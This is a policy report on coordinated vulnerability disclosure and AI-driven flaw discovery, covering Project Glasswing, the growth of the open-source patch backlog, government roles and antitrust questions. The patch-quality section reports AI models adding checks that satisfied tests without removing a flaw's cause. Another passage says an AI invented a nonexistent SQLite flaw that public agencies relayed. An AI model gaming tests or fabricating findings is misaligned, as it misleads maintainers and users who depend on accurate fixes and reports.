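# Government roles in coordinated vulnerability disclosure and cyber risk from frontier AI models

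## How software flaws are reported and fixed, and what AI has changed

A vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake in software or hardware that someone could use to break its security. Coordinated vulnerability disclosure means first telling the people who can fix a flaw, and telling the public only once a fix exists or an agreed time has passed. Security researchers, software companies and a few public bodies developed the practice, mostly as custom rather than law. It suited a time when finding a serious flaw could take an expert weeks.

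Since April 2026, frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) have found software flaws faster than the people responsible can fix them. AI companies ran the first large programmes for handling the results. Governments are now working out what part they should play, which depends a good deal on where in the process backlogs form.

### One flaw from discovery to repair

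The following example is invented, but its order of events is typical. It involves a flaw in a free, open-source library for reading image files. A library is ready-made code that other programs build in, and open source means that anyone can read and reuse the code. Two volunteers maintain the library in their evenings, and thousands of products contain it, including phone apps, office printers and hospital scanners.

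- 2 March 2026: A university researcher, the finder, discovers that a malformed image could let an outsider take control of a program that opens it.
- 3 March: The finder writes to the library's private security address and announces a plan to publish in 90 days, on 1 June. Until then everyone who knows about the flaw keeps quiet. This period is the embargo.
- 17 March: Nobody has replied. The finder turns to a coordinator, a neutral body that passes reports between finders and the people who have to act on them. The coordinator checks that nobody has reported the same flaw before, and gets one of the volunteers on the phone.
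- 24 March: That volunteer, the maintainer, reproduces the fault and confirms that it is real and serious. This is validation. For a commercial product, the vendor's own security team would do it.
- 14 April: The maintainer finishes a fix and starts testing it. An organisation with authority to number vulnerabilities reserves a number for the flaw but publishes nothing yet.
- 28 April: The coordinator passes the fix, still in confidence, to companies whose operating systems and devices contain the library, so that they can prepare their own updates.
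- 19 May: The embargo ends, 13 days before the limit. The maintainer releases the corrected version, the better-organised companies release theirs the same day, and the finder publishes an account of the flaw. Its CVE record, the public entry that identifies it by a standard number, appears in the catalogue.
- 10 July: A regional hospital, the operator in this story, installs the update for its scanners. The manufacturer took three weeks to supply it, and the hospital took another month to test it and find a quiet night. Some of the printers will never get an update at all.

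Public bodies already act as coordinators. CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program* describes how the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency does this. The agency collects reports, removes duplicates, and works with the vendor to analyse and fix each flaw. When possible, it arranges time for users to install the fix before the flaw becomes public. The agency, vendor and finder then disclose the flaw at the same time. Giving users time to install a fix before disclosure is hard with open-source software, because anyone can see the fix as soon as it enters the public code.

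### The 90-day limit and the alternatives

A finder has little power over a vendor apart from the threat of publication. Without a deadline, a vendor can leave a flaw unfixed for years without its customers knowing, but if the deadline is very short, customers learn of the flaw before they can do anything about it. The usual compromise is 90 days, though no law requires it. Google's bug-hunting team, Project Zero, made that deadline common after 2014. If the vendor releases a fix within that time, Project Zero normally waits another 30 days before publishing technical details.

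The 90-day deadline is a negotiable default, and other bodies use different deadlines. If a vendor doesn't respond or won't agree to a reasonable schedule, CISA may publish the flaw as early as 45 days after first trying to contact the vendor, whether or not a patch exists. It may also change the date if attackers are already using the flaw, or if the flaw threatens critical infrastructure or public health.

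Some researchers have long preferred to publish the full details of a flaw on the day they discover it. Vendors then can't stall, and users can at least switch off the affected product. However, attackers can also read the details before anyone has a fix.

A bug bounty is money that a company or foundation offers for valid reports of flaws. These reports usually go through the same private steps as any others.

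Incident reporting differs even more from coordinated vulnerability disclosure. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of how people report faults in AI systems themselves, defines an incident as a real-world event that has already caused harm, loss or a breach of policy, and a vulnerability as a set of conditions that may lead to an incident. The finder in the example above reported a vulnerability and knew of no victims. A hospital that discovers intruders in its network has an incident to report, but may not know which flaw let them in. The difference matters for law because a duty to report break-ins does little to get flaws fixed before attackers use them.

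Coordinated disclosure also has a weakness that no deadline removes. Once a patch is released, attackers can compare the old version with the new one to see where the flaw was. The 19 May patch made a fix available to the library's users but also gave attackers a strong hint, and the hospital stayed exposed for another 52 days.

Attackers were quick to use such hints well before the current models. Metrick, Semrau and Sadayappan (2020), in *Think Fast*, examined 60 vulnerabilities from 2018 and 2019 for the security firm FireEye Mandiant. Attackers first exploited 42 percent of them after the patch was released, in two cases within hours. Shortening the time between release and installation helps, but keeping patches secret would not, because users couldn't install them.

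### What AI has changed

Finding software flaws used to be the bottleneck, but it has become cheap. In August 2025 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of a contest for automated bug-finding systems. The seven finalists found 54 flaws in 54 million lines of code in four hours, at an average cost of about $152 a task, according to CERT-EU's *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now*. They also reported 18 real flaws that the organisers had not planted. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, and gave only chosen partners access to the model.

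CERT-EU, which provides cybersecurity services to the EU's institutions, built a testing system from publicly available models. The system consistently found real, exploitable flaws in production-grade applications, so finding flaws cheaply doesn't require access to the best model. CERT-EU estimates that each new generation of models cuts the cost of the same analysis roughly tenfold.

The bodies that number vulnerabilities registered more than 100,000 in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, according to *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (Loupia, 2026), an article on the French site Clubic that cites figures from the US security firm VulnCheck. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives VulnCheck's exact count as 100,222 on 13 November. CVE.ICU, a separate tracker, had 97,664 the next morning, against 48,150 for all of 2025. In September, experts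 had expected about 96,000 by the end of December. Josh Bressers, a VulnCheck researcher, attributes most of the rise to AI-assisted searching for flaws.

Large vendors account for much of the increase in reported flaws because they now run AI tools on their own code. Microsoft disclosed 642 flaws in July 2026, nearly five times as many as in July 2025, and Oracle fixed 1,449, up from 309 a year earlier, according to *L'IA débusque deux fois plus de failles de sécurité que l'an dernier* (Olivier, 2026).

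The surge in reported flaws doesn't mean that software got twice as bad in a year. CERT-EU attributes it to decades in which vendors underinvested in security, and expects software to have fewer flaws once the surge ends. The explanation seems right, but the forecast assumes that people fix what the models find and that new code doesn't introduce flaws at the same rate. It is also unclear how long the surge will last. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warned in spring 2026 of a coming "vulnerability patch wave". Uren (2026), in *Mythos Fallout, U.S. Government Weighs AI Model Regulation*, replied that there would be many waves, one for each new release of models.

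The number of people who handle vulnerability reports has not grown much. Someone still has to read each report, check whether it is true, write a fix that breaks nothing else, and install it on machines in use. Companies typically take 30 to 60 days to do that last step alone, according to CERT-EU, and much of that time goes to testing. AI tools can help with all of these tasks, but defenders have to check every result, while an attacker needs only one that works.

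Open-source projects felt this first. The team behind curl, a free tool for moving data across the internet, closed its bug bounty in January 2026. In April HackerOne, the largest bounty platform, stopped taking new submissions to its programme for open-source software. Both had been swamped by a mix of real findings and rubbish. On 26 October curl also gave up the embargo for minor flaws, because secrecy took more work than it was worth. It now handles all reports of low and medium severity in public, as Cornelißen describes. Over 90 percent of the reports it had received in recent years fell below high severity, and its lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, hopes that more people will help with them now that they are public.

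Bad reports can also spread widely. In July 2026, the US standards institute NIST, CISA and the Dutch national cybersecurity centre all passed on an alert about SQLite, a very widely used database library. The alert carried the maximum severity score of 10 out of 10. *« Aucun risque pour la sécurité »* (Baba Aissa, 2026) recounts that an AI had made the flaw up and that SQLite's creator had to press hard to get the alert withdrawn. The three public bodies had relayed it without anyone doing what the maintainer does on 24 March in the invented example.

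### How fast attackers move

Attackers exploit very few of the flaws on record. VulnCheck puts the share at about 1.4 percent for 2026, or 1,363 flaws by mid-November. Cornelißen notes that this share has stayed steady while the number of recorded flaws doubled. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the share was about 1 percent in July for flaws that AI discovered. A VulnCheck researcher concluded that AI was so far helping research more than exploitation.

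This is only partly reassuring. When the total number of flaws doubles and the share attacked stays the same, twice as many flaws are attacked. Nobody knows in advance which 1.4 percent will be attacked, and some of the rest may be harmless only because they were fixed in time. Some attacks also go undetected.

*M-Trends 2026*, the yearly review by Google's incident-response business Mandiant, estimated that the mean time to exploit in 2025 was minus seven days, meaning that attackers began exploiting a flaw on average a week before its patch came out (Kutscher, 2026). Officials quote this number most often.

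To calculate the average, analysts take each flaw that attackers have used and count the days from the release of its patch to the first attack they can date. The number is negative if the attack came before the patch. Suppose attackers first used one flaw 45 days before its patch, another 4 days after and a third 20 days after. The mean is (−45 + 4 + 20) / 3 = −7, even though two of the three first attacks came after the patch. A few flaws that attackers exploited in secret for a long time can pull the average below zero.

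The figure of minus seven days leaves out the roughly 98.6 percent of flaws for which nobody has seen an attack, so it does not describe the typical vulnerability. The measure is also sensitive to small choices. Duo's *Time-to-Exploit* reports that in Mandiant's study of 246 flaws from 2021 and 2022, the average was either 32 days or 20, depending on how seven unpatched flaws were treated. The dates of first attacks in that study were often vague or missing.

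Google Threat Intelligence Group defines zero-days as flaws that attackers exploited before a patch was publicly available. They make up most of the exploited flaws in Mandiant's samples, including 97 of the 138 disclosed in 2023, according to *Analysis of 2023 Time-to-Exploit Trends* (matthewnichols, 2024), a post on Google's security forum. Because attackers already know about these flaws, a long embargo mostly keeps the information from victims.

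Other firms count from a different starting point and get positive numbers. TechRadar's *Forget zero-days* reports that Flashpoint, which counts from public disclosure, found an average of 44 days to exploitation for 2025, and that more than 80 percent of the exploited flaws in its data already had a patch or a workaround. VulnCheck's median time from publication of the CVE record to exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. The firms' figures differ, but all are falling.

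AI probably explains little of the fall in Mandiant's average, which began before the strongest models were available. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that the average was 63 days in 2018 and had already reached minus one in 2024. Kutscher does not consider 2025 the year in which breaches came directly from AI.

The evidence for 2026 points more towards AI, and towards flaws that already have a patch. Attackers exploited 141 newly disclosed flaws between January and August, compared with 127 in all of 2025, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026). Google's list is far shorter than VulnCheck's, and no firm sees every attack. Greig (2026), in *Google*, a summary for the news site The Record, reports that the researchers attribute the rise to faster use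 of dangerous flaws after disclosure, not to a flood of zero-days. They think attackers may be using AI to study patches and announcements.

In one case, an AI agent found a flaw in remote-access software made by BeyondTrust. One group of attackers was exploiting the flaw within four days of its disclosure, and five more were doing so within seven days. A company on a 30-day patch cycle would have been vulnerable to all six groups.

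### What a government can do

Governments can enter this process in seven roles, and most of them already hold several at once.

- Funder: paying for shared goods that no single company has reason to keep up, such as the CVE catalogue or the upkeep of open-source libraries.
- Coordinator: taking in reports, removing duplicates, finding the right maintainer and managing the embargo, as CISA does.
- Tester: measuring what new models can do. The UK's AI Security Institute has compared the cyber skills of models from Anthropic and OpenAI.
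- Gatekeeper: influencing who gets the strongest models and when. In spring 2026 the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give Mythos Preview to another 70 companies, according to press reports that Uren cites.
- Rule-maker: setting duties for vendors, model developers and researchers. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report certain vulnerabilities and incidents since September 2026.
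- User of software: patching its own systems, and setting deadlines for its own agencies.
- Holder of flaws: keeping some vulnerabilities secret so that its intelligence services can use them. This sits badly with the coordinator's role, since a finder may wonder where a report will end up. CISA states that reports it collects through its disclosure programme do not go before the officials who decide which flaws the US government keeps.

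## Project Glasswing: a private programme and its measured results

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave member organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had a comparable model. Anthropic designed the programme, chose the members and supplied the model. Public data available by November showed that the large companies in the programme had more than doubled the number of flaws they published and were fixing reported flaws as quickly as before. Thousands of flaws that Anthropic had reported to open-source projects still had no fix.

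### Who got access, and on what terms

Anthropic named twelve launch partners, including itself. The others were the technology companies Microsoft, Google, Apple and Amazon Web Services, the hardware makers NVIDIA, Cisco and Broadcom, the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source projects. All twelve have their headquarters in the United States. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, but did not publish their names. Chinese and Russian companies could not join because Anthropic's terms already barred them from all its models. Independent bug hunters could use only public models.

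Anthropic, a private company, was therefore deciding whose software got checked first, which raises questions of competition and legitimacy. Public bodies that wanted access, such as ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had to ask the company for it.

Members could use the model for defensive work on their own code and on open-source projects. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in usage credits, which they could use to look for flaws or draft patches. It also pledged to donate $4 million to groups that work on open-source security, and only this money could pay for maintainers' working hours.

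Partners at first joined under confidentiality terms, which Anthropic changed in May to let them share their findings. Sharing matters because competitors' products often contain the same libraries, and therefore the same flaws.

IBM joined on 19 May. On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations to the original 50 or so, according to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The new partners came from more than 15 countries and from industries mostly missing from the first group, including power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people. It moved quickly because it expected many other AI companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards against misuse.

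In October Anthropic merged Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program, which lets vetted security professionals use its models with fewer restrictions. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that the combined scheme has three tiers of access.

OpenAI announced a comparable programme, Project Daybreak, in June. It works with several partners under the slogan "Patch the Planet", according to *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet.

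### The partners' published flaws

The most careful evidence on Glasswing comes from *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026), a study from Queen Mary University of London. Mosk collected all 176,384 CVE records published between January 2024 and October 2026, and added 720 flaws that appear only in China's national database. The main test compares 13 partners (the twelve launch partners and IBM) with 267 Chinese firms in the six months before and the six months after the launch.

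Chinese firms are an unusual comparison group for Microsoft and Apple, but a useful one because none of them could get the model at any point, whereas any large Western company might have joined in the June expansion. The Chinese firms also make similar products, such as phones, routers and operating systems.

Mosk estimates this equation:

log(1 + N_it) = α_i + δ_t + β × (Glasswing_i × Post_t) + ε_it

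N_it is the number of flaws in firm i's products that became public in month t. α_i accounts for lasting differences between firms, such as Microsoft's size, and δ_t for anything that affected all firms in the same month. Glasswing_i × Post_t equals 1 for a partner once it has access and 0 otherwise, and ε_it is the unexplained remainder. The coefficient β measures how much faster disclosures grew at the partners than at the Chinese firms.

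The estimate for β is 0.784. Since e^0.784 is about 2.19, the partners published roughly 2.2 times as many flaws as they would have if their numbers had changed by the same proportion as the Chinese firms'. From a baseline of 29 flaws per firm per month, that is about 36 more.

The extra flaws included serious ones. The number of high-impact flaws (those with an above-median score for potential damage) rose by about 150 percent. The number that an attacker can use over the network without a password roughly doubled. So did the number of flaws, such as missing permission checks, that no automatic test can confirm and that a tool can find only by working out how the program is supposed to behave.

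The median time between reserving a CVE number and publishing the record fell from 75 days to 22. This suggests that the partners were not simply clearing out old reports, which should have been waiting a long time. The number of flaws credited to the partners' own security teams rose from about 4 per firm per month to 32.

Mosk also found no measurable slowdown in fixing. The Zero Day Initiative, which passes outside researchers' discoveries to vendors, records when it reported each flaw and when the vendor shipped a fix. Partners took no longer to fix these flaws than before, and the data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13 percent. The teams behind Linux distributions such as Debian and Ubuntu had no access to the model, but their median time to ship a fix for a partner's flaw stayed at one day.

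### How much of the rise came from the model

Anthropic chose some of the world's largest software makers, with large security teams, as partners, so their flaw counts might have risen relative to the Chinese group's anyway. Mosk found no sign of this before March 2026, when partners were already trying the model. The analysis also showed no effect when it assumed the launch had happened a year earlier. Adding nine Russian firms did not change the result, but this is a very weak check because they contributed only 10 flaws in total. Limiting the Chinese group to 27 named technology companies still left a rise of about 90 percent.

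It is harder to say how much of the rise was due to Mythos Preview itself. Chinese firms could not use any of Anthropic's models, including Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February. When Mosk estimates a separate effect for the partners from February onwards, the increase attributed to Mythos Preview falls from about 120 percent to about 63 percent.

Mosk also compares the partners with 26 large firms outside China, up to the end of May. The gap there is only about 40 percent, with a wide margin of error. This is probably an underestimate, because some of the supposedly untreated firms were using the model. One of the 26 is Cloudflare, which Anthropic's progress report of 22 May, *Project Glasswing* (2026), gives as an example of a partner that had found 2,000 bugs.

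So the doubling is best read as the gap between firms with everything Anthropic offered (models, credits, tools and advice) and firms that had to rely on other AI. Mythos Preview probably explains some of this large gap, but the study can't show that it explains all of it.

### Outside researchers and attackers

Outsiders, many of them working for bug bounties, have long done much of the searching for flaws in big vendors' code. Mosk followed 7,237 of them who had at least one credited find in 2024. Those who had worked only on partners' code reported 57 percent fewer flaws there after the launch, and about two and a half times as many in the code of other non-Chinese companies. They were as likely as before to be active in a given month, but had moved to code whose vendors didn't have the model, which is good for those vendors' customers.

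The effect per person is small, about one fewer flaw every two years among the 981 researchers who had done most of their 2024 work on partners' code. Part of the decline may be the continuation of a trend that began in 2025.

The total number of outside reports to partners roughly tripled, from 18 per firm per month to 54, mainly because of people with no credited finds in 2024. These newcomers more than replaced the researchers who left, probably with the help of public AI models.

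More published flaws could also have meant more attacks. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4 percent of the partners' flaws within a month of disclosure. That share fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to the Chinese firms, but the number of exploited flaws did not change. The partners had about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months, both before and after the launch.

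Thirteen firms that each publish 29 flaws a month publish roughly 380 in total, and the 6.5 that attackers exploit are 1.7 percent of them. If the firms publish 760 and attackers still exploit 6.5, the share drops to 0.9 percent even though the number of attacks hasn't fallen. The added flaws were mostly ones that attackers weren't using.

Finding flaws first may still prevent later attacks. Six months is too short to tell, since attackers had probably prepared most of that period's zero-days before April. Mosk calls the fall in the share "suggestive" because, with only 13 partners, the estimates may be less precise than they look. Exploitation is also rare. Attackers exploited only eight of the Chinese firms' flaws from the main window within three months. The counts rule out a doubling of attacks on the partners, but not a moderate rise or fall.

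The number of partners' flaws with publicly available exploit code rose by about two thirds relative to the large non-Chinese firms, roughly in line with disclosures. Attackers have not used most of that code so far, but they could use it against anyone who has not installed the patches.

### The open-source backlog

Partners deal with flaws in their own products privately. Separately, Anthropic has scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and reports the flaws it finds to their maintainers. Under its disclosure policy, a human researcher generally confirms each finding first, and Anthropic labels reports that originated with an AI. Six outside security firms do most of the checking. They reproduce the flaw, judge its severity and write the report.

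The public dashboard kept by Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for 2 November:

- Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws.
- The outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and judged 6,009 to be real.
- Maintainers of 680 projects had received 5,087 reports, of which 3,225 came straight from Anthropic without the independent check.
- Maintainers had responded to 3,635 reports.
- They had released patches for 629 flaws.

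Anthropic also keeps a ledger of individual findings. Until the disclosure period ends, an entry consists mostly of a hash, a string of characters computed from the details of the flaw. Nobody can work back from the hash to the flaw, but once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can check that they match the hash. The ledger lets outsiders follow the programme without giving attackers a list of targets.

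Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck reviewed the ledger in November and was scathing. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) gives the breakdown of its 7,349 entries: 1,654 were duplicates, Anthropic had withdrawn 419, 193 had not yet gone to maintainers, 4,866 were flaws that maintainers knew about, and 217 were marked as fixed. Anthropic had added only 15 fixes since September, while its models had produced nearly 12,000 new findings, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

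The figure of 217 is too low. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) compares it with the 629 patched flaws on Anthropic's dashboard, which includes every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, even if they never answered the report. About 412 of the flaws that Garrity counted as only reported therefore already had a patch. VulnCheck's own tracking also suggests a higher figure, since it found 442 CVE records that credit Anthropic, and vendors usually publish these records together with a fix. Cornelißen also points out that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, which may explain the sharp tone. Anthropic has an obvious interest in showing that more flaws were patched.

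The earlier counts come from Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, a mailing-list post that quotes the dashboard in May, and from Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. Together they show how the backlog has grown:

| | 22 May | 8 September | 2 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
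| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | about 2,300 | 5,087 |
| Patched, on the dashboard | 97 | 421 | 629 |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | about 1,900 | 4,458 |
| Marked fixed, in the ledger | – | 202 | 217 |

According to the dashboard, maintainers patched 208 flaws between September and November, not 15, but they also received about 2,800 new reports. That is roughly four patches and fifty new reports a day. Many of the reports were still well within the usual 90 days, so some patches will follow. Even so, the number of unpatched reported flaws tripled in less than six months.

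### How much of the backlog is real

Some of these reports describe nothing dangerous. Outside firms had reviewed only 17 percent of the candidates, and the dashboard lists 94.2 percent of those as valid. That figure includes duplicates and real bugs that maintainers see no reason to fix.

Claude also overrates severity. In September, among findings that both Claude and a maintainer had assessed, Claude rated 91.5 percent as high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3 percent that way.

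The curl project received 45 reports from Anthropic and had to read them all. Of the 34 that curl had published by November, VulnCheck counted 19 that were not vulnerabilities, six of low severity and nine still awaiting a decision. Results from one project are weak evidence about the other 679.

Delayed reporting creates further waste. The ledger contained two duplicates in September and more than 1,600 in November. Garrity had warned that the longer Anthropic held on to findings, the more often someone else would find the same flaw first. Maintainers patched 18 flaws before Anthropic reported them.

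*Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic had found over 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities by 8 October but had reviewed only about 6,000 by hand. Anthropic's response is OSS Scanner, a free service that regularly scans projects whose maintainers sign up. Maintainers sort the findings themselves, which gets reports to them sooner and leaves Anthropic with less to review. However, it also shifts the work to maintainers, who have the least time for it.

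### Why partners kept up while the backlog grew

Mosk's results and the ledger mostly concern different software, which is fixed by different people. Microsoft pays engineers to repair Windows. When Mozilla tested Mythos Preview on its Firefox browser, its developers found and fixed 271 flaws for a single release. By contrast, open-source maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported by 22 May. Anthropic explains in its progress report that companies fix their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers who have to go through coordinated disclosure. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down.

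Mosk's measure of speed also leaves out unfixed flaws, which would reveal a backlog, because a flaw enters the Zero Day Initiative data only once the vendor has shipped a fix. Partners could be fixing some flaws as quickly as ever while the number of unfixed flaws grows.

There are signs that undisclosed flaws are piling up. Anthropic reported that its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in about a month, most of them still undisclosed. Mosk's estimate implies only about 470 extra disclosures a month across the 13 firms. Mosk concludes that the shortage of people to fix flaws may be affecting those that are not yet public.

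The comparison is rough, because the 10,000 came from about 50 partners and not every fix gets a public record. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, yet Mosk's data contain no published Cloudflare flaws for April and May and only about five for the following four months. A company that runs software on its own servers can repair it without telling anyone, so CVE records can't show whether Cloudflare fixed nearly all of those bugs or hardly any.

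Microsoft's numbers are hard to interpret for a similar reason. It published an average of about 100 flaws a month before the launch, 178 a month in April and May, and 592 a month from June to September. Microsoft expected its batches of patches to keep growing "for some time". That suggests a long queue of known flaws, but the published counts cover only flaws that have left the queue, so they don't show how many remain.

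AI may eventually clear some of the backlog, and many partners already use Mythos Preview to write patches, but the evidence on patch quality is discouraging. Mierczuk and colleagues at the password-manager company 1Password asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to fix six serious and complex flaws. They counted a patch as successful only if it closed every known way to exploit the flaw and didn't wrongly change what the program did. Few patches passed. The models often closed some routes and left others open, or added a check that satisfied the tests without removing the cause. Six difficult flaws are a small sample, and better models may do better, but for now maintainers still need to understand the code well enough to recognise a bad AI-written patch.

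A released patch also protects only those who install it. Mosk recorded when vendors and Linux distributions shipped fixes, but had no data on when hospitals, companies or households applied them. Anthropic's dashboard lacks this data too. For these organisations and households, a doubling of published flaws means more updates to test and install.

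## Why public bodies are said to be needed, and the objections

Project Glasswing worked best for companies that pay engineers to repair their own products. Much of the argument for a public role concerns everyone else, such as volunteer maintainers with thousands of unfixed reports and hospitals weeks behind on updates. The rest concerns power, competition law and rival developers, and would apply even if every flaw had been fixed on time. Of the argument's five premises, some support public spending and others support public rules, so a reader can accept one without the rest.

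### Defenders who cannot pay

The first premise is that security is partly a public good, meaning something that benefits people whether or not they paid for it. Suppose fixing a flaw in a shared software library would cost $20,000 in programmer time and save each of 1,000 companies an expected loss of $200. The fix is worth $200,000 in total, but no company gains by paying for it alone. A company has more reason to fix a flaw in its own product, because it loses customers if the product fails.

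In *Beyond Glasswing*, Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) are most worried about what they call trailing-edge organisations, such as hospitals, utilities and port authorities. These run critical systems but have long spent too little on security. Many avoided harm because skilled attackers were scarce and had better targets. AI makes attacks cheaper, so obscurity protects these organisations less.

Ee and Kraprayoon expect the market to respond slowly. Security firms have little reason to design products for a small and fragmented group of customers, and AI developers lack the know-how to do it. Hospitals could offer higher pay, but training enough security staff takes years. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) likewise concluded that defenders will need new incentives and new ways of coordinating to keep pace with the threats.

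The Internet Governance Project, a research group that favours decentralised solutions, answers that operators already have a strong financial interest in protecting their networks and their customers' data, and will use good tools if developers provide them. Glasswing's membership also widened within two months to include power, water and healthcare organisations.

That argument is convincing for a bank or a cloud company. It is less convincing for a hospital, where patients bear much of the harm when a scanner stops working, or for a volunteer maintainer, who has no profits to protect. A hospital also needs more than access to a model. Ee and Kraprayoon point out that someone there has to supervise the tool and fit it in without interrupting care. The number of unpatched reports to open-source projects tripled while Glasswing was growing. However, these problems are mainly an argument for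 more money and staff, and they give a government no particular reason to decide who may use a model.

### The power to choose who defends first

The second premise is about that decision. Elly Rostoum of CEPA, a think tank on US-European relations, wrote that Anthropic was in practice behaving like a regulator by setting the terms of disclosure, access and deployment. No public body could have forced the company to hold back Mythos Preview. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* concludes that the public had reason to be relieved but was not protected. Within weeks there were reports that unauthorised users had accessed the model, which made the company's own security a public concern too.

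In a paper, Aspen Digital, the Aspen Institute's technology programme, identifies two practical problems with leaving such choices to one company. No developer knows all the software that runs phone networks, power grids and factories, so even a well-meant selection will miss some of it. Companies left out can't tell whether the developer judged them unimportant, forgot them or preferred its existing customers. Meta and Oracle, for example, were not among Glasswing's named launch partners, and outsiders could not tell why.

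One objection is that companies normally choose their own customers, and that Anthropic chose cautiously. A more worrying objection is that a government might make worse choices. The White House opposed wider access to Mythos in the spring. In June it imposed export controls for 18 days on Mythos and on Fable, a version with more safeguards. Security experts quoted by the Internet Governance Project objected that the controls took the best tools away from defenders without good reason.

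The administration was openly at odds with Anthropic at the time. The dispute shows why people fear that access could be used politically, though it doesn't prove that the controls were a punishment. A government with this power could favour friendly companies, and outsiders would struggle to check a decision based on classified evidence.

Anthropic itself accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments, provided they do so under a law with a fair, transparent process grounded in technical facts. This seems the best reply to both objections. Accountability requires published criteria, reasons for each decision and a way to challenge it. All three are still missing if an unexplained decision moves from a company to the White House.

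### Competitors in a closed group

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Soon after Glasswing's launch, Madhavi Singh argued in ProMarket, an online publication on competition policy, that the programme might break this law in two ways. First, some of the world's largest companies were exchanging technical data and best practices in private, which could lead them to act alike in the market. Second, they had a tool that their competitors couldn't get. Google could use Mythos Preview to harden its browser while rival browser makers waited, and CrowdStrike had access that smaller security firms lacked.

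US antitrust agencies have long said that companies may share genuine security information. In October 2000 the Department of Justice told the Electric Power Research Institute that it would not challenge a plan to exchange information about cyber attacks, provided participants kept to security and did not discuss prices, purchasing or future products. In April 2014 the department and the Federal Trade Commission applied the same reasoning to industry generally. They said that threat information is usually technical and very different from prices or business plans. The Internet Governance Project therefore calls the antitrust obstacle a myth.

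The two sides are mostly talking about different conduct. If Microsoft tells Apple about a flaw in a library they both use, it is doing what the agencies approved. But neither the 2000 letter nor the 2014 statement dealt with exclusive access to a powerful product, which is the harder part of Singh's case.

Singh would still have to show that Glasswing's members agreed to keep rivals out, because US law generally lets a company choose its customers on its own, and Anthropic chose the members. The case has also weakened since Singh made it, because Anthropic began letting partners share their findings in May and admitted about 150 more organisations in June.

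Singh suggested that Anthropic ask the Department of Justice for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge a plan. The department could have asked how long the exclusive access would last and how partners would keep the model out of their ordinary product development. It issued such letters quickly for medical suppliers during the Covid-19 pandemic.

But that route was closed in April. According to Morrison Foerster's *Better to Ask for Permission or Roll the Enforcement Dice* (2026), the programme had been inactive since 2021 and the department restarted it only on 8 July 2026. Replies used to take three to six months, and they do not bind courts or private plaintiffs.

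Fear of antitrust law can also stop cooperation that the law might allow. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) reports that in-house lawyers at AI companies are reluctant to let their researchers contact researchers at other firms. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, testified that antitrust concerns had kept its members from discussing how to counter distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a competitor's model.

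The legal reassurance has also weakened. The agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in late 2024. The 2014 statement never offered a safe harbour, as Venable's *FTC and DOJ Issue Antitrust Policy Statement on Sharing Cybersecurity Information* (2014) noted at the time. Congress added an antitrust exemption in the 2015 information-sharing act, but a stopgap keeps that law's protections in force only until 11 December 2026. Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend them through 2035, according to DiMolfetta's *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (2026).

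In July, U.S. senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), which would add protection for companies that exchange information about listed AI security risks. The companies would have to prove in court that they acted in good faith and had practically no other purpose. The protection does not cover boycotts, so it would not resolve Singh's complaint about shutting out rivals.

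Another clause in the bill would protect agreements to delay or limit a model's release if the companies notified the Department of Justice first. Just Security supports the bill and discloses that the article's writers had developed a legislative proposal on the subject and advised the sponsors.

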